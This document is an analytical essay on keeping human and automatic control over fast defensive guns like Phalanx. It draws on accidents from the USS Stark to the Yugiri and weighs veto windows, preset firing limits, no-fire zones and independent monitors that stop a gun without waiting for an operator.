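Approving each target once, before it comes within range, is much more practical. An attentive operator could approve the engagement in the 12 to 50 seconds between detection and the first round, without delaying the gun. The danger is that the gun won't fire if the warning is poor or the operator isn't ready.

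### USS Stark

On the night of 17 May 1987, both conditions seemed to be met on the USS Stark. The ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf, and its crew had known about an approaching Iraqi fighter for about an hour, but they never fired. Two Exocet missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy inquiry that reconstructed the attack minute by minute. The times below come from the redacted report that the U.S. Navy (2018) made public.

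| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The sailor operating the Phalanx leaves for the toilet without telling the officer in charge of the watch |
| 21:03 | With the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks to send a standard warning. The officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:04 | A colleague sends somebody to find the missing operator |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship. Nobody in the combat information centre notices |
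| 21:07 | The fighter launches its first missile. The officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The fighter launches its second missile. The Stark sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report doesn't reach the officer. Both missiles hit |

The Phalanx was in standby throughout, and the U.S. Navy inquiry found that nobody had even put it into manual mode. Three days after the attack, the captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, and that they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

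Fear of an accident explains why a crew would choose manual over automatic, but not why nobody was at the controls. The inquiry put more weight on the watch officer, who gave "little or no credence" to the idea that the fighter might attack. The Stark is therefore weak evidence against approval as a design, because its gun never reached the point where someone could approve firing.

The captain also said that only seconds remained once the lookout saw the missile. That was true, but the crew had missed earlier chances. According to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the fighter launched the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles away. At 600 miles an hour, an Exocet takes more than two and a half minutes to fly that far, much longer than it takes to switch the gun to automatic.

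It is less certain that the gun would have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the inquiry's report as saying the combat system could have defended the Stark "if properly employed". But the missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the area the Phalanx could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clearer shot. A wrongly connected wire had also made the gun fail one of its system tests from time to time. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* were troubled that the gun hadn't sounded an alarm, as it should have done even in manual mode, though this would be less puzzling if the gun was in standby.

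The officer's disbelief was reasonable. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. American commanders in the Gulf also worried about shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft by mistake. Given that record, the fighter was very probably harmless to the Stark, and firing at it from a distance would have been a bad decision.

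Switching the Phalanx to automatic was a separate decision that carried much less risk. The crew expected the fighter to pass four nautical miles away, well beyond the mile or two at which the gun opens fire. In automatic mode, the gun would probably have ignored an aircraft that kept to that course. It would have been ready to fire at a missile, and a missile flying at the ship is very unlikely to be harmless.

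### When a stop is worth the risk

An operator who doubts a target has to weigh two possible losses. Let *p* be the chance that the target is harmless, *W* the loss from firing at it wrongly and *H* the loss if a real threat hits. Let *k* be the chance that firing prevents the hit. The expected losses are:

loss from firing = pW + (1 − p)(1 − k)H

loss from stopping = (1 − p)H

If the gun fires, it either hits something harmless or fails to stop a real threat. If it stops, any real threat gets through. Stopping is better when its expected loss is lower, which simplifies to:

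stop when p > kH / (W + kH)

Suppose a hit on the ship (*H* = 100) is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet (*W* = 10), and the gun never misses (*k* = 1). The threshold is then 100/110, or 0.91, so the operator should stop the gun only if the target is at least 91% likely to be harmless.

Other situations give very different thresholds. The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

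| Situation | H | W | k | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea, possible friendly jet | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Same, but the gun stops only half of missiles | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Same gun, but the contact may be an airliner | 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Gun near a town, rocket heading for crowded barracks | 50 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Gun near a town, rocket heading for empty ground | 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

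The threshold for stopping the gun falls when the gun is unreliable, because stopping an ineffective gun gives up little protection. It falls much further when a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Near a town, it depends mainly on where the rocket will land. If the rocket will hit an empty field, even a 2% chance that the contact is a helicopter is enough reason not to fire.

The rule also shows why the same doubt can justify a stop in one place and not in another. Suppose an operator's doubts are right about 15% of the time. On the ship in the first row, the operator should let the gun fire despite the doubt. If the contact may be an airliner, the same doubt is just enough to justify stopping the gun.

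The rule can also help a designer choose between approval and veto. An operator's silence adds no information, so the gun's default should depend on how often its targets are harmless. If one target in 100 is harmless and the threshold is 0.91, the gun should fire unless somebody refuses. If the threshold is 0.14, a weapon with Patriot's record in 2003, when about 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft, should wait for approval.

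### What the rule leaves out

The hardest part is knowing *p*. An operator with two seconds to decide can't calculate a probability, and a wrong label on the screen will make *p* look much lower than it is. The rule is more useful before a watch begins, when a commander can work out roughly how sure the operator should be and explain that in words.

It also leaves out the harm that rounds do when the target is real. Shells that miss a rocket over a town, or fragments of the rocket itself, can hurt people below. If the expected loss from this is *S*, whether or not the target is real, the threshold becomes (kH − S)/(W + kH). When *S* is larger than *kH*, the gun should never fire, because firing does more damage than it can prevent.

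If the stop comes after the first 150 rounds, *W* should include only the damage that further rounds would do, and *k* should be only the chance that they would destroy the missile.

The rule assumes that the only choices are to fire or to stop the gun altogether, and that a stop is final. Refusing to fire on a single contact risks less than a full stop. A ship may also have chaff or another weapon in reserve, which reduces the expected loss from stopping.

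A more basic objection is that the rule adds up everyone's losses as if they were interchangeable. Sailors on a warship have accepted some risk of attack, but airline passengers never agreed to risk being shot down to protect those sailors. A commander who thinks this matters can make *W* larger, but the formula provides no way to calculate how much larger.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

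The group presents the proposal as a way to keep a human in the loop, which implies that the weapon would wait for approval. A law that required only a five-second gap would also permit a weapon that fired after five seconds without approval, so the law would need to specify whether the weapon must wait for approval.

The five-second figure comes mainly from research on drivers taking over from automated cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites evidence that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. The group calls it a conservative minimum and accepts that operators also need training, a good display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

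This evidence is stronger for the claim that one second is too short than for five seconds in particular. If the computer has labelled a target wrongly, looking at the label for five more seconds might only make the operator more confident in it.

The argument for an upper limit is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* supports it with combat research showing that people identified targets less well when position data arrived about ten seconds late. That research shows the harm of old information, but not what happens when someone with current information waits ten seconds before deciding.

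The group also says, citing Hawley's account of the accident, that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the missile hit the British Tornado in 2003, but Hawley gives no such time. The group acknowledges that the accident doesn't prove a five-second delay would have prevented it.

One objection is that an enemy without such a rule could shoot first. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that American weapons already operate with delays in their data links, and that Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. These examples show that some delay is tolerable, but not that five more seconds would be.

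### The exemption for the fastest guns

The proposal exempts active protection systems on vehicles, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. It also exempts other interceptions of incoming weapons, which would cover Phalanx when it fires at a missile. People have the least time to intervene with these systems, so a critic could fairly say that the rule exempts the cases where the problem is worst.

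Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that for these systems the time available is "a function of physics, not doctrine". A vehicle's protection system has only milliseconds to defeat a rocket, and no law can extend that time. The target is also a projectile with nobody inside.

This reply is convincing for vehicle protection systems, which a five-second delay would make useless. It also holds for a missile that Phalanx detects late. An Exocet crosses the last mile in six seconds, so a gun that detected it a mile away and waited five seconds would have one second left to fire.

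But the second half of the reply assumes the machine has identified the target correctly. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that exempts incoming missiles would have exempted that engagement too. Phalanx could make the same mistake. A clearer rule would exempt particular guns in particular places while a commander expects an attack, instead of exempting types of target.

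Waivers have a similar weakness. If a commander had to request one for each engagement, it would never arrive in time, so any useful waiver would have to cover a whole mission or deployment. Notifying Congress might discourage careless use, but once the waiver was in force, the operator would have no more time to react than before.

### Making the veto window longer

Physics sets the time available only once the missile is on the radar. People choose how far away the radar can see and when the gun announces what it intends to do. The window is:

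veto window = (distance at announcement − distance at opening fire) / missile speed

A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 3.3 seconds to cover each kilometre. If Phalanx announced its target as soon as the radar locked on, the operator would have between 8 and 18 seconds to refuse without delaying the first round, based on the published distances. Against a missile flying twice as fast, the operator would have 4 to 9 seconds. So if a naval gun announced its targets early, it could offer a five-second veto for many of them without delaying fire or needing an exemption.

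Other sensors can add much more warning time. The Earth's curvature hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is close. A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at three metres only from about 23 kilometres away, which is 77 seconds before impact at 300 metres a second. A radar aircraft can detect it from much further away. Before the attack on the frigate Stark, an American radar aircraft was tracking the Iraqi fighter when it was still about 200 nautical miles away, and the destroyer Coontz passed the fighter's position on to the Stark.

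Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer Coontz had shown how to use such a warning. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, when an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the plane, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. The fighter never turned towards the ship, but the crew had prepared to defend themselves without having to decide whether the pilot was hostile.

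Announcing earlier causes more false alarms, because the gun has less data on a distant contact and more of the aircraft it announces will later turn away. Operators get tired of false alarms. One of the Stark's electronic warfare operators had turned off the sound of the missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. To reduce this problem, a gun could show a distant contact silently at first and sound the alarm only when the contact was a few seconds from the point of firing. The operator could veto firing at either stage.

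## Limits set before the gun starts firing

Unlike a longer veto window, a preset limit works even if nobody at the console is paying attention. The designer or the crew decides in advance where the gun may point, what it may shoot at and for how long, so nobody has to react once firing starts. But whoever sets the limit has to guess what the next engagement will look like.

### End-stops and cut-outs

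A mechanical end-stop is a block of metal that the turning mount runs into. It needs no computer, so it still works when the software fails or a gear breaks. A gear broke at Lohatlha, where the gun relied on clamped barrels and its end-stops were reportedly missing. End-stops also leave an arc that the gun cannot cover. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the mount turns about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves 60 degrees behind it uncovered. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation for the gun's maker, Raytheon, calls for at least two guns at each site on land to cover every direction.

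An end-stop fails if nobody fits it, if a crew forgets to move it for a new position, or if it is too weak. NavWeaps lists the mount's acceleration as 8 radians per second squared. If the motors can brake equally hard, a mount turning at its full 115 degrees a second needs a quarter of a second and about 14 degrees to stop, so the motors should start braking at least 14 degrees before the end-stop. The mount then hits the end-stop at full speed only if the motors or gears have failed, and the designer has to make the end-stop strong enough for that.

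A cut-out lets the gun turn freely but blocks firing while the barrels point at its own ship or crew. A cam on the mount can break the firing circuit at those angles, or a computer can compare the barrels' position with a stored outline of the ship. Cut-outs suit naval guns, which may have to swing across the ship's mast to follow a missile.

The outline of the ship needs a margin because the gun keeps turning until the cutoff takes effect. At full turning speed, Phalanx swings about 1.5 degrees between rounds. In the hundredth of a second a relay takes to open, it turns about one degree. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to respond, the gun turns 11 or 12 degrees and fires seven or eight rounds. The outline also goes out of date when a shipyard adds an aerial or a helicopter lands on deck, and it doesn't include people walking about.

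A cut-out also doesn't protect anything beyond the ship. In May 1994, the Phalanx on the cruiser Lake Erie fired two rounds while the ship was berthed at Pearl Harbor. Sailors were testing the firing circuit and had not properly checked the gun for leftover ammunition. The Navy believes the rounds landed on an undeveloped mountainside.

### Electronic no-fire zones

An electronic no-fire zone applies the same idea to places outside the ship or base. The crew marks a sector on a map or display, and the software keeps the gun from firing into it. Martin lists "programmable and dynamic no-engage sectors" among the features a site's defences should have.

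"No-engage" and "no-fire" can mean different things. A gun whose software ignores targets inside a sector may still fire shells into it, because rounds that miss a target in front of the sector will carry on into it. NavWeaps gives Phalanx's naval ammunition a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, but the rounds can travel 5,500 metres with the barrels raised to 45 degrees. To protect a friendly ship, a no-fire zone has to cover every line of fire that could reach the ship, out to nearly four times the gun's maximum effective range.

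A no-fire zone also stops the gun from firing at any missile that comes through it. One zone 20 degrees wide blocks fire across an eighteenth of the horizon, which a commander might accept. Four escorts with a zone each would block more than a fifth. Zones fail when somebody enters the wrong bearing, or when the software stores them relative to the ship's bow and the ship then turns.

### A maximum burst with renewed permission

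Phalanx already has burst limits. The Federation of American Scientists' page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the settings as 60 rounds, 100 rounds or continuous fire. According to NavWeaps, a later version matched burst length to the type of target, which saved ammunition and let the gun engage more targets.

A burst limit works best as a safety measure if the gun cannot fire again without new permission, because the limit then holds however slowly the operator reacts. At 75 rounds a second, a 60-round cap ends the burst after 0.8 seconds. Without the cap, the gun would fire 375 rounds if the operator took five seconds to realise that the target was friendly.

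The 60-round limit is a disadvantage when the target is real and needs more rounds to destroy. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the speed of an Iraqi Silkworm missile fired at the battleship Missouri in 1991 as 605 knots, or 311 metres a second. Suppose a similar missile flies straight at a ship, Phalanx opens fire at 1,490 metres and needs 150 rounds to destroy it, and the operator takes one second to renew permission after each burst. The table leaves out the shells' flight time.

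| Cap | Most rounds at a wrong target if nobody renews | Time to fire 150 rounds | Missile's distance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,550 | 2 seconds | 870 metres |
| 100 rounds | 100 | 3 seconds | 560 metres |
| 60 rounds | 60 | 4 seconds | 250 metres |
| 30 rounds | 30 | 6 seconds | It hits the ship after 4.8 seconds |

With the 60-round cap, the gun barely finishes in time, and wreckage from a missile destroyed 250 metres away could still reach the ship. In February 1983, the frigate Antrim's Phalanx hit a practice drone at close range, and the debris bounced off the sea, struck the ship and killed a civilian instructor. If the operator took two seconds for each renewal instead of one, the missile would arrive before the third burst began. On early guns, restarting the barrels could add up to half a second each time, according to NavWeaps.

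An operator could avoid the pauses by renewing permission during the burst. People take about 0.55 seconds to choose between two buttons, so they could do this within 0.8 seconds. But someone who has to press "continue" twice in two seconds will soon do it without thinking, and then the cap protects nobody. It makes more sense to use a strict cap in exercises, in peacetime and near friendly forces, and to remove it when the crew expects missiles.

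Slowing the gun is a milder version of the same limit. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024) lists two firing rates, 3,000 and 4,500 rounds a minute. At the lower rate, the gun would fire 100 rounds in a two-second mistake instead of 150. But it could fire only about 240 rounds at the Silkworm before impact, instead of about 360.

### Limits on speed, size and direction

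Phalanx's speed limits can keep the gun from firing at some friendly aircraft. A minimum of 200 metres a second would exclude a jet flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres a second, and still let the gun fire at the Silkworm. It would also exclude helicopters and slow drones, which Martin counts among the threats to a defended site. The gun could still fire at a friendly jet flying faster than the minimum.

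A size limit is less dependable because radar measures the strength of an echo, not the size of the object. A cloud of chaff weighs very little but gives a strong echo. An attacker who knew that a gun ignored strong echoes could fit a reflector to a missile.

The crew can also limit the directions from which the gun accepts targets, for example to the side facing an enemy coast, but this fails if a missile takes a roundabout route. The land-based Phalanx has a better version of this limit because it predicts where a rocket or mortar shell will land. Martin describes it as engaging targets that can reach the defended area. The gun therefore needn't fire at a rocket heading for an empty field, provided the prediction is accurate and the field is still empty.

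### Firing authority that expires

A crew can switch a gun to automatic for good reason and then forget about it. If permission to fire automatically lasted only ten minutes, the gun would return to manual mode unless somebody renewed the permission. Permission could instead cover a set number of targets, so that a gun cleared to fire at one drone would need a new order before firing at the next target. Some legal limits on how long and where a weapon may operate have a similar purpose.

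Permission to fire could run out during an attack. The gun should at least finish any engagement it has started, and an alarm should sound a minute or so before permission expires. Even then, a distracted crew could be left with a gun that doesn't fire, as happened on the USS Stark.

Renewing permissions can also become a habit. On an eight-hour watch, ten-minute permissions would need renewing 48 times, and few people would think hard about the fortieth. Longer permissions tied to a reason, such as "until the convoy is through the strait", would probably get more thought.

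### Shells that destroy themselves

A self-destructing shell limits the harm from rounds already in the air, whereas the other limits can only keep rounds from being fired. NavWeaps lists a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 metres for the land-based Phalanx's explosive shells, so as many as 277 could be in the air over that distance when somebody presses the stop button.

Martin's sales claim that this ammunition "eliminates collateral damage" is overstated. Shells that blow up in the air still drop fragments, and some may fail to blow up. If one in 100 failed, a 300-round engagement would drop about three live shells on whatever was below. Shells can also hit an aircraft or a building before they self-destruct.

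Warships mostly use solid tungsten rounds because they penetrate missiles better than explosive shells do. Switching to explosive shells would reduce the danger to distant ships but might stop fewer missiles.

### USS El Paso, 1989

On 11 October 1989, the American cargo ship El Paso was firing its Phalanx at a practice drone about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea because the system still classified it as a threat. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

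A burst cap alone would not have helped, because the second engagement was a new burst. Permission to fire at only one target, ending at the first hit, would probably have prevented the accident. This limit has almost no downside in an exercise, since no real missile is on its way.

A no-fire zone over the Iwo Jima would also have worked, if it covered the line of fire and not just the drone's position. A minimum elevation for the gun might have worked too. A gun that follows a falling drone lowers its barrels towards the horizon, where the other ships are. If the gun could not fire below two degrees, its line of aim would pass 70 metres above the sea at two kilometres, and the rounds would drop about 20 metres below that line by that distance. In a war, this limit would stop the gun from firing at a missile just above the waves, so it suits only exercises with high-flying drones.

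A stop button might have helped too. A drone hit at a height of 100 metres takes at least 4.5 seconds to fall into the sea. A safety officer ordered to press the button as soon as the drone was hit would have had a clear signal and could have pressed it in about half a second. An officer who waited for a sign of trouble would have seen none until the second burst, too late to save anyone hit by its first rounds.

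### USS Jarrett, 1991

On 25 February 1991, a gun on the frigate Jarrett accidentally hit the battleship Missouri, which was shelling an Iraqi-held island in the Persian Gulf. According to the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst" at the Missouri's chaff. The Missouri was two to three miles away, and its former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit it. One went through a guest cabin and the rest bounced off. Nobody was hurt.

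Accounts differ about whether a missile was in the air. The Department of Defense places the burst during the attack in which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down a Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later, after the Gloucester had left and another British destroyer, the Exeter, had mistaken smoke on shore for a sign of a missile launch. A crew with its gun on automatic couldn't safely assume that the second alarm was false. In either case the crew would have renewed its authority to fire, so having that authority expire would have been little help.

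A minimum target speed should have helped, because chaff soon slows to about the speed of the wind, far slower than any anti-ship missile. If the Jarrett's gun had a sensible minimum, either its radar measured the chaff's speed wrongly or the software failed to apply the limit. The Department of Defense doesn't explain the malfunction. A preset limit can fail along with the rest of the gun if it depends on a faulty measurement.

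A cut-out that broke the firing circuit whenever the barrels pointed towards the Missouri would have been more reliable, because it depends only on their direction. At two miles, the battleship spanned less than five degrees of the horizon, so a zone 25 degrees wide would have left a generous margin. The zone would have covered the line of fire, because the chaff was between the two ships. Self-destructing shells would also probably have protected the Missouri, because they are meant to explode at a little over two kilometres and the ship was at least three away.

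Nobody could have stopped a quick burst by hand. Someone who took two seconds to react would have pressed the button after the burst ended, while some of the rounds were still flying toward the Missouri.

### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a target past the ship west of Hawaii. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the next day that Japanese officials suspected a mechanical fault. The officials said the gun's programming was supposed to keep it from shooting down the plane.

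In October, The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japanese investigators had found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position. They faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake. Because the error was human, the Yugiri needed a limit that the gunnery officer's order couldn't bypass, rather than a backup for a faulty part. If the gun did have programming to protect the jet, either the crew had not switched it on or it did not cover this situation.

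Most target limits would have been useless here because the jet and the target were moving at the same speed along the same path, and the crew had to be able to hit the target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that the target was made of radar-reflecting material, so a limit on echo strength might not have distinguished them either.

Timing could have separated the jet from the target if the cable was long enough. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official put the cable at 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the first figure gives a gap of 23 seconds and the second about half a second. The longer figure is much easier to believe, because towing a target for a live Phalanx on a 100-metre cable would have been reckless.

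With the longer cable, the jet would have passed the ship more than 14 seconds before the target came within effective range. That is enough time for a radio call, so a lock on the firing circuit could have prevented the gun from firing until a second person confirmed that the jet was past. The delay would not have affected the exercise.

A burst cap would have come too late to save the aircraft, although it might have reduced the danger to the two airmen. The gun was firing 50 rounds a second, so a burst capped at 60 rounds would still have lasted 1.2 seconds, and a few hits can bring down a jet. A stop button would also have been unlikely to help, because the officer who gave the order thought it was right. Somebody else would have had to spot the mistake and press the button within about a second.

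### When friendly forces move

The Iwo Jima and the Missouri moved slowly enough for a crew to keep a no-fire zone over them by hand, but the A-6 moved too fast for that. In the table, a friendly ship or aircraft starts in the middle of a 20-degree no-fire zone and moves straight across the line of fire. The last column shows how far off the zone's angle would be if its position data were ten seconds old.

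| Friend | Distance from gun | Time to leave the zone | Error after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at 20 knots | 2 kilometres | 34 seconds | 3 degrees |
| Jet at 340 knots | 2 kilometres | 2 seconds | 41 degrees |
| Person walking | 100 metres | 12 seconds | 9 degrees |

No crew can redraw a zone every two seconds, but the zone can move automatically using live position data from friendly forces' radio reports or from the coded replies of an identification system. Martin's land-based Phalanx can connect to an identification radar at the site, but the slides list the connection as optional.

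The protection then depends on accurate, current data. If a jet stops reporting, the software can leave the zone where it was, but the zone's position will be wrong within seconds. It can delete the zone and leave the jet unprotected. Or it can widen the zone as the data gets older. After ten seconds, the zone would have to cover 41 degrees on each side of the jet's last position, nearly a quarter of the horizon in total. During a three-hour failure like the one that affected the cruiser Gettysburg's data link, the widening zone would stop the gun from firing in any direction.

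A reasonable compromise is to widen the zone for a few seconds, warn the operator and then require approval for each target. The commander should choose the rule in advance, because a ship under missile attack may need a different rule from a ship on a quiet patrol.

Correct data can also fail to reach the weapon. On the night the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the strike group's lawyer saw the supposed missile marked with friendly symbols. A no-fire zone that moved with the jet would have helped only if the cruiser's own computer had received the same data.

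Friendly aircraft also fly towards the targets that guns need to shoot. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, the jet's crew at first thought the Gettysburg was firing at an attack drone they had been looking for. If they had found it, a no-fire zone around the jet would have protected the drone as well. An enemy who could forge a friendly position report would get the same protection without a jet nearby.

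Fishing boats, villagers and sailors in the water send no position reports, so a no-fire zone updated from those reports does not cover them. Protecting them requires either a fixed no-fire zone that covers everywhere they might go, or a monitor that can detect people and stop the gun during firing.

Defenders can instead keep everyone else away from the gun. This makes a fixed zone safe again, but it is disruptive and depends on coordination. In February 2026, the US aviation regulator suddenly closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, shutting the city's international airport for several hours, reportedly because border officers had used an experimental laser weapon against drones without coordinating its use first.

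## Monitors and interlocks that stop the gun without waiting for a person

Some faults in a chemical plant, like some in an automated gun, cause harm before an operator can respond. Plant engineers guard against these faults with devices that act by themselves, and don't count even a well-trained operator as the safeguard.

### Process safety time

In *Process Safety Time*, the British industrial equipment users' association EEMUA defines process safety time as the time from a failure to the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. A safeguard has to work within that time even in the worst conditions.

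According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a guide for control engineers, ten seconds is too short to rely on a person, and standards call for giving an operator 10 to 15 minutes to respond before a plant can count the response as a layer of protection. The guide's own example allows two minutes if tests show that operators consistently act in time. Even when the response counts, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lets a plant assume that a basic alarm with an operator response cuts the risk by at most a factor of ten. This means the plant must expect the response to fail at least one time in ten.

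The process safety time of a gun depends on the fault:

| Fault | What happens before anyone is hurt | Process safety time |
|---|---|---|
| Broken mount, as at Lohatlha | The gun swings 90 degrees and fires along the row | About 0.8 seconds |
| Phalanx opens fire on a friendly jet a kilometre away | The rounds reach the jet | About 1 second |
| Phalanx mistakes an approaching jet for a missile | The gun tracks the jet, aims and fires | About 12 to 50 seconds |

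All but the longest of these times are far too short for a chemical plant to rely on a person as the safeguard, and even the longest, 50 seconds, is less than the two minutes in the guide's example. Mistaken identity leaves the crew the most time, but they get no warning of it.

Nobody can recall a round, so the device has to act before the gun fires, even though the harm comes only when the round lands. A device that cuts in half a second after Phalanx opens fire on the jet is within the process safety time but about 38 rounds too late. Process engineers have a similar problem. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, says the usual definition only partly helps in setting response times for equipment. The committee plans to add a separate term, "maximum equipment response time".

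### What a monitor measures

An automatic monitor is a separate device or program that checks the gun while it runs and stops it without waiting for a person. An interlock prevents the gun from firing unless a stated condition is met. The same sensors can serve both.

The simplest monitor compares where the gun should be pointing with where it is pointing. It needs its own angle sensor on the mount, because the gun's sensor may be the part that has failed. If the monitor trips at a difference of five degrees and takes 20 milliseconds to cut the firing circuit, a mount swinging at 115 degrees a second turns another 2.3 degrees in that time, so the gun stops firing about seven degrees off its target. At Lohatlha, the neighbouring gun was 90 degrees away, but the crews had set their guns to manual, so the monitor would have needed to store the direction in which they clamped the barrels. On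 a gun with a mechanical trigger, the monitor would also need a device to block the trigger.

This check detects broken gears, failed motors and corrupted signals to the mount, but not a computer's command to aim at a friendly jet. In that case the gun points where the computer told it to, so the check finds no error.

A monitor can also count the rounds the gun fires without a valid radar track. Tracks sometimes drop out briefly during a normal engagement, so the monitor has to allow a short gap. Phalanx can fire 15 rounds in a gap of 0.2 seconds. An interlock that blocks firing without a track might have prevented the cruiser Lake Erie's accidental shots in port, since there was no target. But the sailors were testing the firing circuit, and that test may require the crew to bypass the interlock.

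The most ambitious check is for a friendly ship, aircraft or person in the line of fire. The monitor can compare the barrels' direction with reported positions, or use its own camera or identification equipment. This check works best on a firing range, where the organisers can know everyone's position. In battle, it depends on the same position reports as a moving no-fire zone.

The monitor stops the gun by opening a relay in the firing circuit. Like a well-designed stop button, it should stop the gun if the monitor itself loses power. The monitor needs its own processor and power supply. A display should show the crew which check tripped, because a crew that doesn't know why its gun stopped may reset it.

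### Twenty milliseconds instead of two seconds

Suppose a monitor reads its sensors every 5 milliseconds, takes up to 5 more to compare the readings and needs 10 to open the relay. It would stop the gun within 20 milliseconds. Phalanx fires 1.5 rounds on average in that time, and would fire 150 if a person took two seconds to stop it.

The monitor's 20-millisecond response time starts only when the fault becomes measurable. If the monitor waits 0.2 seconds to be sure that the track has gone, Phalanx fires about 17 rounds, still far fewer than 150. The equipment may also slow with age. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* recommends designing a safety function to stay fast enough until the end of its service life. If wear doubled the monitor's response time to 40 milliseconds, Phalanx would fire three rounds.

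The advantage is smaller on a machine gun such as the M240 on the Bullfrog turret. The monitor would have to release the trigger, which takes longer than opening a relay and doesn't stop a runaway gun.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aerospace engineers have developed this idea as run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version with a primary controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. The primary controller does the work and can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. When the monitor predicts that the machine is about to break a safety limit, the switch hands control to the backup, which makes a simple, safe move.

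This approach lets engineers check the safety parts thoroughly without proving that the complex primary controller is safe, and they needn't repeat the work whenever somebody updates that controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The safety parts also have to stay simple because, according to the FAA VAIL Project, which explains such systems for light aircraft, the work of checking a system grows exponentially with its complexity. Aviation already has a standard for the approach, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

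A monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. A gun mount turning towards a forbidden direction has the same problem. Its highest safe speed is:

highest safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × angle left)

If Phalanx can brake as quickly as it accelerates, at 8 radians per second squared, it can safely turn toward the boundary at up to 96 degrees a second when it is ten degrees away. The limit falls to 68 degrees a second at five degrees and 30 at one degree. The monitor should start braking whenever the mount exceeds the limit for its position. If the brakes don't respond, the monitor can still cut the firing circuit before the barrels reach the boundary.

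Some run-time assurance systems change the primary controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. This would suit the motors that turn the gun, which could slow down near a boundary. It makes little sense for firing, because moving the aim a few degrees to avoid a friendly ship would make the rounds miss the missile.

Designers also have to choose when the primary controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as there is no longer a danger of crossing the limit, while a latched one waits for a separate condition, such as a reset by a person. A gun with a broken mount needs a latched system, because otherwise it could start firing again each time it swung back through its proper direction.

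### The Air Force's ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the instructor, flying nearby, saw the danger and radioed three orders to recover, which the unconscious pilot could not obey. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

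Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over until the jet is clear.

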